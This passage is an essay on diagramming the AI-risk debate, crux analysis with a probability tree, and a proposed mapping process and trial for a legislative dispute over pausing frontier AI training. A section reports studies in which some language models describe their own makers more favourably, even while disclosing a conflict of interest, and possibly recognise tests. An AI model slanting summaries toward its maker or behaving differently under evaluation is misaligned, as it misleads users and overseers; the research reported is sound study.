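The forecasting study's participants spent eight weeks looking for their cruxes by talking to each other. Other people have tried to shorten that search by diagramming the debate themselves, mostly from published arguments. This lets an analyst include the arguments of people who would never agree to meet, but the analyst can't ask them to point out mistakes.

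### The 2019 diagram

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the hypotheses that divided researchers working on AI alignment. Its central boxes are questions about whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether AI's abilities will jump suddenly, and whether current machine learning methods will scale up to AGI. Other boxes hold arguments, catastrophe scenarios, and approaches to research.

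An arrow means that one box counts for or against another, not that one follows logically from the other. For example, a sudden jump in AI ability would leave less time to correct mistakes. A researcher who expects one therefore has more reason to want something close to a proof that a system is safe before anyone runs it, rather than plan on fixing problems as they appear. The diagram helps explain why two researchers who both think AI is dangerous work on such different things.

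Cottier and Shah left out premises they thought the field already accepted, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. An outsider who doubts that claim cannot record the doubt on the diagram. Cottier and Shah also focused on one kind of danger, AI systems working against people, partly because it interested them.

One reader complained that the diagram excluded the deliberate misuse of AI to cause harm, and the possibility that AI makes other disasters, such as nuclear war, more likely. The reader also noticed that no box asked whether AI developers would be careful. That is a serious gap even in a technical diagram, because fixing problems as they appear works only if companies fix the causes and not just the symptoms. A co-author agreed that this seemed a real crux, but thought too little had been written about misuse to map it yet.

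Another reader returned to the diagram two years later and found several connections missing, including any link from the scaling of machine learning to a world with many powerful AIs. Some weak connections were deliberately left out to avoid clutter, but a reader can't tell whether a missing arrow means that there is no connection, that the connection is weak, or that nobody thought of it.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a larger model that builds on the diagram, with software that accepts probability estimates. One box can influence many others, so a belief about how suddenly AI improves can affect several scenarios at once. Because of this added complexity, readers need a long time to learn the model.

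### The 2026 tree

*We made a map of the doom debate*, by Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues (May 2026), presents a much simpler structure, an interactive tree. "Doom" is slang for an existential catastrophe, and "p(doom)" for its probability. The team built the tree at AI Safety Camp, a three-month online programme in which teams work on safety projects. They set out to find the smallest set of assumptions needed for human extinction, but the tree they produced is a form that people can fill in with their own beliefs.

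The team wanted a structure that everyone could accept, whatever they thought about AI, and called this "worldview independence". They decided that every part would have to be a mathematical statement, because people agree on little else. The basic statement is:

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

Here E is the event people fear, such as an existential catastrophe within 30 years, A is a set of possible worlds, and the vertical bar means "given". If someone thinks there is an 80% chance that our world is in A, where the probability of E is 19%, and a 20% chance that it is outside A, where the probability is 2%, then the total probability of E is 0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 2%, or 15.6%.

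The tree applies this rule four times:

- AI makes the catastrophe more likely, or it doesn't.
- Where AI does, most of the danger comes from a single AI, or from several.
- Where it comes from a single AI, that AI has an internal model of the danger, or it has none. A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power trusted to order retaliation would have none.
- Where the AI has such a model, it expects the catastrophe, or it doesn't, perhaps because it has made a mistake.

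Users estimate how likely each branch is and how dangerous the world at the end of it would be, and the software combines these estimates by multiplying and adding. Drawing the branches made the team realise they had been assuming that a dangerous AI would want to cause a catastrophe. They now think it considerably more likely than before that a powerful and otherwise well-aligned AI could cause one by mistake.

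### Which numbers matter

The tree's sensitivity analysis shows how much the total would move if a user changed one number. In Herrington's example, person A gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in worlds where the danger comes from several AIs, and person B gives 15%. If A adopted B's figure, which is 5 percentage points higher, A's total would rise by 2.2 points, so A must give that branch 44% of the weight (2.2 ÷ 5). A could reach 44% with, for instance, an 80% chance that AI makes things worse and a 55% chance that several AIs are responsible if it does. If B adopted A's figure, B's total would fall by 2.4 points, so B gives the branch 48%.

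Changing the probability of a split changes the total risk only if one side of the split is more dangerous than the other. Someone who thinks one powerful AI is as risky as several could raise the probability of there being only one from 10% to 90% without changing the total.

Crux analysis compares two people's trees. For each number, it shows how far each person's total would move towards the other's, or sometimes away from it, if they adopted the other's figure. Suppose Priya and Tom fill in the tree with the two weights from Herrington's example, and neither splits the single-AI branch any further.

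| World | Priya's weight | Danger, says Priya | Tom's weight | Danger, says Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't add to the danger | 20% | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Danger mostly from several AIs | 44% | 10% | 48% | 15% |
| Danger mostly from a single AI | 36% | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Total | | 15.6% | | 9.2% |

Priya puts the total risk at 15.6% and Tom puts it at 9.2%, but she is less worried than he is about several AIs, a danger she puts at 10% and he puts at 15%. If Tom persuades her to accept his estimate of that danger, her total rises to 17.8% and the gap between their totals grows from 6.4 points to 8.6. If she persuades him to accept hers, his total falls to 6.8% and the gap grows to 8.8. The question is still worth discussing, since one of them may well be wrong about it, but because agreeing on it can move their totals further apart, a conversation shouldn't be judged by whether the totals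 converge.

Priya and Tom's main crux is their estimate for the single AI. If Priya adopted Tom's 5%, her overall probability would fall to 6.6%, and if Tom adopted Priya's 30%, his would rise to 17.2%. The software can find this crux immediately, whereas two people arguing about "AI risk" might spend an evening on a branch that matters less to their disagreement.

However, the tree doesn't show two people how to proceed once they find where they disagree. A crux here is only a number on which they differ, and nothing in the tree indicates what evidence would change either figure. In the forecasting study, most cruxes were events that people could check by 2030. The preset worldviews need even more caution because they are AI-generated estimates of what prominent people believe, based on their public statements, and those people haven't endorsed them. Comparing two presets may show a disagreement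 that neither person would recognise.

### Whether every worldview fits

The equation is true for any choice of A, including whether it rains in Geneva next Tuesday. Accepting the mathematics therefore gives people no reason to accept these four splits.

Even the first split is hard to define, as Herrington's team admits. They treat a world as AI-driven if AI makes the catastrophe more likely overall. Suppose AI would cut the risk from nuclear war and pandemics from 5% to 1%, while adding a 2% risk of its own. The total falls from 5% to 3%, so this world belongs on the branch where AI doesn't increase the risk, although AI causes two-thirds of the risk that remains. The team also describes the split as "AI-caused or not", and someone who reads it that way would put the same world on the opposite branch.

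Readers were more bothered by the tree's questions. One thought it irrelevant whether an AI has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted to know instead whether AI would improve slowly or fast, whether current alignment techniques would keep working, and whether governments would take the risk of extinction seriously. Another dismissed that question and the one about what the AI expects, and thought the most important questions were whether countries would agree to a strong treaty banning dangerous AI development and how hard alignment is. The 2019 diagram had boxes for some of these questions, but none for governments.

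The team replied that "AI" includes old-fashioned systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, so the tree has to separate machines that represent what they are doing from machines that don't. Users can account for when AI arrives by changing the time frame of the whole tree. The team also conceded that parts of any shared structure would be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others". That is honest, but it largely gives up on worldview independence, because some people who fill in the tree will find that it leaves out what they are worried about.

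Rittel and Webber would have expected this, since they held that choosing how to state a wicked problem is a large part of the dispute. The tree divides worlds by facts about AI systems: how many are dangerous, what they represent and what they expect. A person working through it will naturally think about how to design AI. A tree that began with "Do governments agree a treaty?" would obey the same equation but make the same person think about diplomacy. One member of the camp's team built a separate model, which starts from how quickly society can correct harm and treats AI as one cause of harm among many.

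Herrington's team mention early on two people whose disagreement can serve as a test case for the tree. The AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it above 99.99%. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what each man said on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and find where the premises conflict. Most of the disagreement was about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. They also differed on whether a large number of good AIs could make failures recoverable, and on whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technology applies when there is no second chance. The tree's split between one AI and several relates to recoverability, but the tree has no question about gradual improvement, so LeCun and Yampolskiy could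 express their main disagreement only through the probabilities they gave for other questions.

A model's structure affects the total probability as well as the topic of discussion. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for AI to cause an existential catastrophe, with Nate Soares's, in which any of several conditions is enough. Someone who knows nothing about these questions might enter 50% for every condition, and the total would then depend only on the structure. Carlsmith's would give a risk of 1.6%, and a version of Soares's with six independent conditions would give 98.4%. The camp's tree, which resets every value to 50%, gives a total of 50%.

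A person's answers to the individual steps in a diagram may imply a different conclusion from the one they already hold. In *Map of AI futures*, an earlier interactive flowchart, users enter the probability of each step towards a good, ambiguous or catastrophic future. One reader's answers gave an 8.9% chance of extinction and a 1.1% chance of a good outcome, with nearly everything else ambiguous, but the reader believed that the chance of a good outcome was 88%. The chart may have lacked the paths that the reader thought most likely, as the reader suspected, or the reader's beliefs may have been inconsistent. The mismatch is worth knowing about either way, but the chart can't show which explanation is right.

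*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on catastrophic misuse and some kinds of loss of control, lists the structure, scope and level of detail of risk models among the field's open questions.

### Compared with a dialogue map

The numbers show how much weight each branch carries, which IBIS does not. Priya can see from the tree that halving her estimate for several AIs would lower her total by 2.2 points, while halving her estimate for a single AI would lower it by 5.4. If she has one afternoon to read about the subject, she can spend it on the single-AI branch. Numbers also reveal disagreements that might otherwise be missed, since two people can both call a catastrophe "a real possibility" when one means 1% and the other 40%.

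But the tree does not contain Priya's reasons, so Tom has to ask why she wrote 30%. On a dialogue map, her reasons would appear beneath the answer, and Tom could attach a question to the one he doubted.

Reasons also affect the arithmetic, because one belief often underlies several estimates. If Priya decided that alignment was easier than she had thought, she would probably lower her estimates for a single AI and for several AIs together. Halving both would cut her total from 15.6% to 8.0%. The sensitivity analysis changes one number at a time, so it doesn't show the effect of her view on the difficulty of alignment, which may be her most important belief. *Varieties of doom*, an essay by someone who used to give a p(doom) of 12%, objects more broadly that p(doom) combines several concepts whose parts are all entangled.

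The same problem affects the ranges that users can enter when they are unsure. In the mode that Herrington's team recommends, the software draws each probability independently, so an estimate that is too high on one branch often offsets one that is too low on another. But someone who is too pessimistic about alignment will be too pessimistic on both branches, so the resulting range for the total is too narrow. The alternative mode sets every number to its extreme at once, which usually makes the range too wide.

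The tree also has no place for options. A legislator deciding whether AI models should need approval before release could reasonably fill it in twice, once assuming the requirement becomes law and once assuming it doesn't, and compare the totals. But the legislator would have to work out the law's effect on every branch unaided, and nothing in the tree would prompt them to think of a third option. In the conversation about approval, "Test them before anyone uses them" came up because somebody objected to the question.

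The trees also leave out values. If approval lowered the risk from 15.6% to 14%, the legislator would still have to decide whether that was worth delaying useful products, and people with identical trees could answer differently. Whether this omission matters depends on the dispute. In the podcast's arguments about existential risk, Koçak and colleagues classified 40% of the underlying disagreements as about causes, 26% as about forecasts and only 11% as about values. The exact shares are uncertain because their language models had to infer many of the premises, and speakers left over 40% of their value judgments unstated. The guests were also mostly discussing how dangerous AI is. They would probably have disagreed more about values if the host had asked whether to halt its development for ten years.

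In disputes about AI companions, values and definitions played a larger part, though the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. For example, Eugenia Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute that people feel less lonely, but he doubts that time with an artificial partner is as good as time with a person. Estimating probabilities would be little help here, because they could agree on every number in a tree about loneliness without resolving their disagreement.

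## Designing a mapping process for a dispute about AI strategy

Suppose a legislative committee is considering whether to make AI companies pause the training of frontier models. Some witnesses say a pause is urgent and others say it would be a disaster, and the two groups seem to be describing different problems. The committee could commission a series of dialogue mapping sessions. Nobody appears to have tested such a process on AI strategy, so any design is a proposal based on evidence from other kinds of meeting and a good deal of common sense.

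### Whether the method fits

Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, goes through Rittel and Webber's ten properties of wicked problems and argues that governing AGI has all of them. The most convincing match is that each way of stating the problem implies a remedy. People who see AGI as an engineering problem want better algorithms, those who see it as an unemployment problem want governments to intervene in the labour market, and those who see a lack of international law want a treaty. Someone who thinks AGI could escape human control may want to ban it before it exists. Doker concludes that no optimal solution exists, so regulators should combine imperfect measures and keep revising them instead of waiting for a complete framework.

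Some of the other matches are loose. Rittel and Webber's "no stopping rule" was about when planners can stop working on a problem, but Doker applies it mainly to the technology, which might keep improving itself or resist being shut down. Doker also treats the European Union's failure to mention AGI in its AI Act as a one-shot decision with lasting effects, though legislators can amend an act.

Mapping doesn't depend on these looser matches, because Doker's list of rival explanations already shows that people disagree about what the problem is in a way that affects what they would do.

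### What studies could settle first

Parts of the dispute about a pause are tame, or nearly so. The committee could commission work on these before the first session.

| Question | What would help to answer it | What would stay in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Would inspectors notice a secret training run? | An exercise in which one team hides a run and another looks for it | How much cheating is tolerable |
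| Do current safety tests find dangerous behaviour? | Planting faults in a model and counting how many the testers find | What to do when the tests are inconclusive |
| How long would foreign rivals take to catch up? | Forecasts that someone scores later | Whether being overtaken is worse than the danger |
| What would a six-month pause cost? | Economic estimates from people on both sides | Who should bear the cost |

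Doker is probably right that no amount of predictive analysis can fully anticipate AGI's path. But a decent forecast of how long rivals would take to catch up would help the committee decide about a six-month pause, even if nobody can say what AI will be like in 2040.

Before hiring a mapper, the organisers should ask a few people on each side whether answers to these questions would change their minds. If most say yes, the committee should pay for the studies and postpone the sessions.

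### The opening question

"Under what conditions, if any, should companies pause frontier training?" is a better question than "Should companies pause frontier training?" The second question allows only two answers, and most participants will already have given theirs in public. With the first, someone who wants a pause now can answer that the conditions already hold, and a firm opponent can answer that none would justify it. Everyone else has to name a condition, which can then be developed into a crux.

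This wording still makes a pause the main option. Someone who thinks the real danger is a few companies becoming too powerful may find it irrelevant. The mapper can test the draft question on an engineer, an economist, a security official and a trade unionist. If two of them object to the wording before answering, the committee should start from "What should the government do about frontier AI?" and list the pause as one possible answer.

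The first question to attach is "What do we mean by a pause?" A pause could mean one company stopping for a month, every American company stopping until its models pass a test, or a treaty that stops everyone. Many people would support one of these and oppose another. Unless the mapper records them as separate ideas, the group may spend its first session arguing against a version that none of its members want.

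### Participants and mapper

About twelve people is a sensible number, with at least two from each camp, because a lone representative tends to feel obliged to defend everything the camp has said. Developers and safety researchers will be easy to find. The organisers will have to look harder for people who would enforce a pause, people who know how data centres work, and people who would lose from a pause, such as patients hoping that AI will speed up research on their disease. They should also look for people whose jobs AI is replacing, since they might gain from a pause.

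People outside rich countries are the most likely to be missing from the discussion. Doker warns that supposedly universal rules for AGI may be Western ones, and cites an experiment in which people's views on whom a self-driving car should save varied by region. One participant from Kenya can't speak for Africa, so it would be better to interview several people abroad and add their points to the map, with a note that nobody has debated them yet. The organisers should also publish the names of organisations that declined to come, because readers may otherwise assume that a missing argument is a weak one.

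Both sides need to accept the mapper before they see how the map turns out. The organisers could draw up a list of six candidates and let each side strike off two. After the first session, either side should be able to ask for a replacement without giving a reason. The committee should pay the fee itself, since a mapper paid by an AI company or a campaign group would be suspected of bias even if the map were fair.

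### Private sessions and a public map

The sessions should be private because participants may face consequences for concessions they make in public. An employee of an AI company who says that a six-month pause would be bearable may have to explain the remark at work, and a campaigner who admits that a pause could delay a useful drug may lose supporters. The public map should describe participants by role and contain only wording they have approved.

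Outsiders then have to take the map on trust. To make that easier, each camp could send a silent observer who can publish a short note on whether the map was fair. Competing companies should get legal advice before discussing a joint pause, because competition law may limit what they can agree to. The committee should still hold public hearings, since voters are entitled to hear legislators defend their decision.

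### Forecasts, draft agreements and stopping

A question is ready for forecasting when the group can say what would count as an answer and by what date. "Will models become dangerous?" is too vague, while "Will an independent evaluator report by the end of 2027 that a leading model can copy itself to another computer without help?" is much closer to ready. Each participant writes down a probability privately, then says what they would think of a pause if the answer were yes and if it were no. If hardly anyone's view would change, the group should drop the question, however interesting it is. The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned forecasters found that the answers to several popular questions would hardly change anyone's view.

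A draft agreement is worth trying once several people from different camps support the same measure, even if their reasons differ. It will probably have to be conditional. For example, it might require companies to stop training runs above a certain size if an evaluator reports a certain ability, and let them resume when they can show that they can contain it. The group should then apply the draft to some awkward cases, such as a company disputing the test or the ability appearing first in a foreign model. If the supporters disagree about what the draft requires in these cases, they have agreed only on its wording.

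A wicked problem has no natural stopping point, so the committee has to decide in advance when to stop. Four two-hour sessions over six weeks, with a fifth for corrections, would be a reasonable start. The sessions should end sooner if one of them adds no new questions or ideas, or if the committee has to vote. They should continue past the limit only if both sides ask for more.

### Language models as assistants

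Software could take over much of the typing and sorting. *BCause* (Anastasiou and De Liddo, 2025) describes an online platform that turns a meeting transcript into issues, positions and arguments, which a human moderator then corrects. The moderator can set how many positions the platform extracts for each issue (three to ten), how many arguments for each position (one to four), and the balance between pros and cons.

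Those settings could distort a map badly. If a group raised seven objections to a pause and the software kept four, the map would omit three of them. A setting that evened out the pros and cons could also hide that nobody had defended an idea. Anastasiou and De Liddo had not yet measured how accurate the maps were.

Bhatia, Parent and Bhatia (2026), in *Guided Sensemaking*, propose a system for written discussions. One AI agent questions the writer about gaps in a draft, another maps the draft, and a third merges the result into a shared map that links back to the original posts. They have not yet evaluated the system. They cite an earlier experiment in which people who brainstormed with IBIS-based agents each had more ideas and reported less hesitation than people who brainstormed only with other people. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether such agents can record an opponent's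 argument fairly.

In the example that Bhatia and colleagues use to explain their system, the map misstates a student's claim. The student writes that collaborative documents "can be very confusing", especially spreadsheets with many rows and columns. The map records this as "Collaborative editing is confusing", with information overload as the reason. This leaves out "can be" and the spreadsheets, and adds a reason the student never mentioned. In a dispute about a pause, the same kind of error would turn "A pause could help China if it lasted for years" into "A pause helps China".

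Whoever checks a draft map should look for lost qualifications, reasons that nobody gave, different points merged into one, and missing minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* compared how well summaries captured different people's opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a question about tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for people who thought their view differed from most Americans' than for everyone else. Scores were also lower for opinions that were unusual in content, but these mostly came from different people. The checker should therefore ask participants who think they are in the minority whether the map covers their view, and separately search the transcript for arguments that came up only once.

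Asking a second model to do the checking may not be enough. In the same study, general-purpose models' ratings of summaries never correlated with people's ratings above 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement, though newer models may be better judges. Human experts have biases too, which is why *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining (2024)* proposes combining software with a crowd of ordinary readers instead of relying on a few experts to pick out the key arguments. For a map of the pause dispute, one checker from each camp would be a simple version of this.

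The committee has reasons not to simply ask a model whether to pause. In a blog post, *can AI solve “wicked problems”?*, the political theorist Levine accepts that a model might help with the part of a wicked problem that comes from lack of knowledge. But these problems also involve moral choices, and somebody has to have the standing to make them. Levine worries that people will accept AI's answers anyway, because they are instant and cheap and nobody can prove that a human answer is better. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* similarly recommends keeping language models "at arm's length" from formal decisions. Participants may also object to AI, so the organisers should ask them before using it even for drafting.

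### When a developer's model maps a dispute about developers

The most capable models come from companies that a pause would affect, and there is now good evidence that some models favour the companies that made them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from four of the companies described their own company's controversies more favourably than the other comparisons would predict. On a scale where 1 means total partiality, the estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The newest models from the first four companies were the least partial, which could reflect real progress or a better ability to recognise a test.

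Most of these effects are small, and a reader would be unlikely to notice them in a single answer. A map contains dozens of choices about what to include and how to word it, so a slight lean could add up.

An experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a mapper does. A user asks models for research papers, with short summaries, to help decide whether to leave an interesting job for a duller one with better pay. One such paper suggests that employees can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, cited it in 50% of its answers when the new job was at Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper as more favourable to moving when the move was to Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no bias on this task, and Google's leaned slightly against Google.

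Asking a model to disclose its bias offers little protection. Most models in this experiment mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time. Claude Fable 5 mentioned a conflict of interest in over half its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but those answers still leaned towards Anthropic.

Removing names works better. Betley and colleagues also asked two AI agents to choose the best of several answers labelled with different models' names, and the agents favoured some names even though one model had written every answer. Asking the agents to load only what a fair assessment needed removed this bias in one agent but not the other, while telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. But identities are hard to hide in a discussion of AI companies, since a model could recognise its maker from a description of the company's safety policy.

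Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers doing politically sensitive work use models from more than one company, or no models at all. Using several would help if each model favours its own maker, but it would not remove a bias that all the models share, and all the frontier developers have money at stake in whether training continues. Neither study tested whether models are biased about a pause.

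For twelve people in a room, a human should draw the map. Models from two or three companies could then read the transcript, with the names removed, and list anything the map leaves out. The organisers can also swap the names of two companies in the transcript and ask the same model for its list again. If the wording becomes more favourable to the company that made the model, they should discard both lists.

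### Objections

People with a stake in the outcome may come to bargain. A company that would lose money every week of a pause has reason to exaggerate the difficulties, and a campaign group may refuse to name any condition for restarting. A mapper can't make them sincere, but it would help to invite people who know an organisation's thinking but don't negotiate for it, such as a researcher instead of the head of public policy, and to promise that nothing on the map commits anyone. If the parties are already haggling over the text of a bill, the committee needs a mediator. A long discussion also benefits whoever prefers the status quo, so the committee shouldn't delay legislation while the sessions run.

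Secrecy is harder to deal with. Companies hold the results of their own tests, and the test that decides which models the American government reviews is classified. The mapper can still write down the question and who holds the answer. Before the answer is revealed, each side says what it would conclude from each possible answer. An inspector whom both sides trust could look at the evidence and report only the answer, for example that a company's monitoring had missed half the faults that testers planted. If the company refuses, the mapper should note under its claim that nobody else has checked it. When most of the cruxes are secret, the sessions will mainly produce a list of documents to demand, which may be useful to a committee with the power to demand them.

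A map may also become outdated, for example if it was drawn in March and rests on an assumption about AI's abilities that a new model disproves in May. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which assumptions each conclusion depends on, so that when somebody withdraws an assumption, it can flag every conclusion that rested on it. In a test scenario written for the paper, a team chooses a technology based partly on an assumption about long-running documents. When that assumption changes, the software has to flag the choice but not an unrelated decision about access. A mapper could do much the same by hand by writing "assumes no model can do this yet" and the date beside an idea. Both methods work only for assumptions that someone has recorded.

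This makes a map easier to update, but it doesn't make people think faster. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that deliberation is inherently slow because people need time to understand each other and change their minds, and AI can't remove that need. So if a model is already causing serious harm, the government should act under whatever emergency powers it has and hold the sessions afterwards.

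A map also gives a weak argument as much room as a strong one, so a company could have its staff add thirty cons. After the last session, each participant could privately mark the three arguments that most affect their view, and the published map would show how many people on each side marked each argument. An argument that nobody marked, even on the side it supports, probably deserves little attention. An argument that only one person marked may still be right, so the marks shouldn't decide what stays on the map. The mapper can also ask for a source for any factual claim and write "no evidence offered" if nobody provides one.

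The bluntest objection is that power will decide the matter anyway. A president who wants to win a race with China, or a company with a large lobbying budget, doesn't need to answer anything on a map. Hoppe and Turnbull distinguish between puzzling and powering, and better puzzling won't supply the votes. A map could even help the powerful by making a decision they have already taken look like the result of a fair discussion.

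The committee can reduce that risk by promising, before the first session, to reply in writing to the main arguments against whatever it decides. This would take little work and give the losing side a commitment to hold the committee to. If the committee won't promise even that, the organisers should tell the participants that the most they can expect is to learn something from each other.

### A trial

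A legislature that expects to commission many such processes should first find out whether the map adds anything to a well-run conversation. The fairest way to do this is to assign groups at random to either a mapped session or an ordinary facilitated one.

Each group would have six people, three who favour a pause and three who oppose one, and would talk for two hours. Every session, mapped or ordinary, would have a facilitator and an assistant. The assistant would draw the map on a shared screen in the mapped sessions and take notes that nobody sees in the ordinary ones. Facilitators in the ordinary sessions should also restate people's points aloud and check that they have understood them. Otherwise, better results in the mapped sessions might come from this checking, which can be done without a map. Each team should run both kinds of session equally often, so that one gifted facilitator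 doesn't skew the comparison.

The main outcome should be whether opponents accept each other's summaries. The organisers pair each supporter of a pause with an opponent. After the session, with the map out of sight, each writes 150 words on what the other thinks and why. The other then answers yes or no to "Would you accept this as a fair statement of your view?"

People who enjoyed the session may say yes out of friendliness. To check for this, everyone should write down their own view beforehand, and judges who don't know which kind of session it was should compare the summaries with those statements. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, participants similarly wrote down their own opinion before rating how well a summary represented it. Participants should also summarise their partner's likely view before the session, since some will understand it already.

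The organizers could also count new options and repeat the summaries a month later. They shouldn't treat agreement about the pause as success, since participants can reach a shared understanding without agreeing.

The number of groups depends on some assumptions. Suppose opponents would accept 50% of summaries after an ordinary session and 70% after a mapped one. Suppose also that the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The usual formula gives the number of people needed for each kind of session:

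(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² = 90.2, or 91 people

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The formula treats the 91 people as independent, but people in the same group share a conversation, so their results will be similar. If the correlation within groups is 0.1, a study with groups of six needs 1.5 times as many people (1 + 5 × 0.1). That is about 137 people, or 23 groups, for each kind of session.

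| Summaries accepted, ordinary and mapped | Correlation within groups | Groups of each kind | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 0.1 | 23 | 276 |
| 50% and 70% | 0.2 | 31 | 372 |
| 50% and 60% | 0.1 | 97 | 1,164 |
| 50% and 60% | 0.2 | 129 | 1,548 |

In the most favourable case, the total rises to 52 groups and 312 people to allow for one group in ten dropping out. Thirteen teams could each run two sessions of each kind. Finding thirteen people who can map a live argument may be the hardest part, given how few of Selvin's trainees kept it up. All the percentages are guesses, so a pilot with six or eight groups should come first, mainly to learn how many summaries people accept after an ordinary session.

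The organisers won't find 312 leading experts on AI strategy, but they could recruit engineers, policy staff and graduate students who already have firm views on a pause. These participants have less to lose by conceding a point than a company's chief scientist does, so the map might help them more than it would help the committee's witnesses. A trial of this size also couldn't reliably detect a gain of five percentage points, but a gain that small would hardly justify the cost of training mappers.
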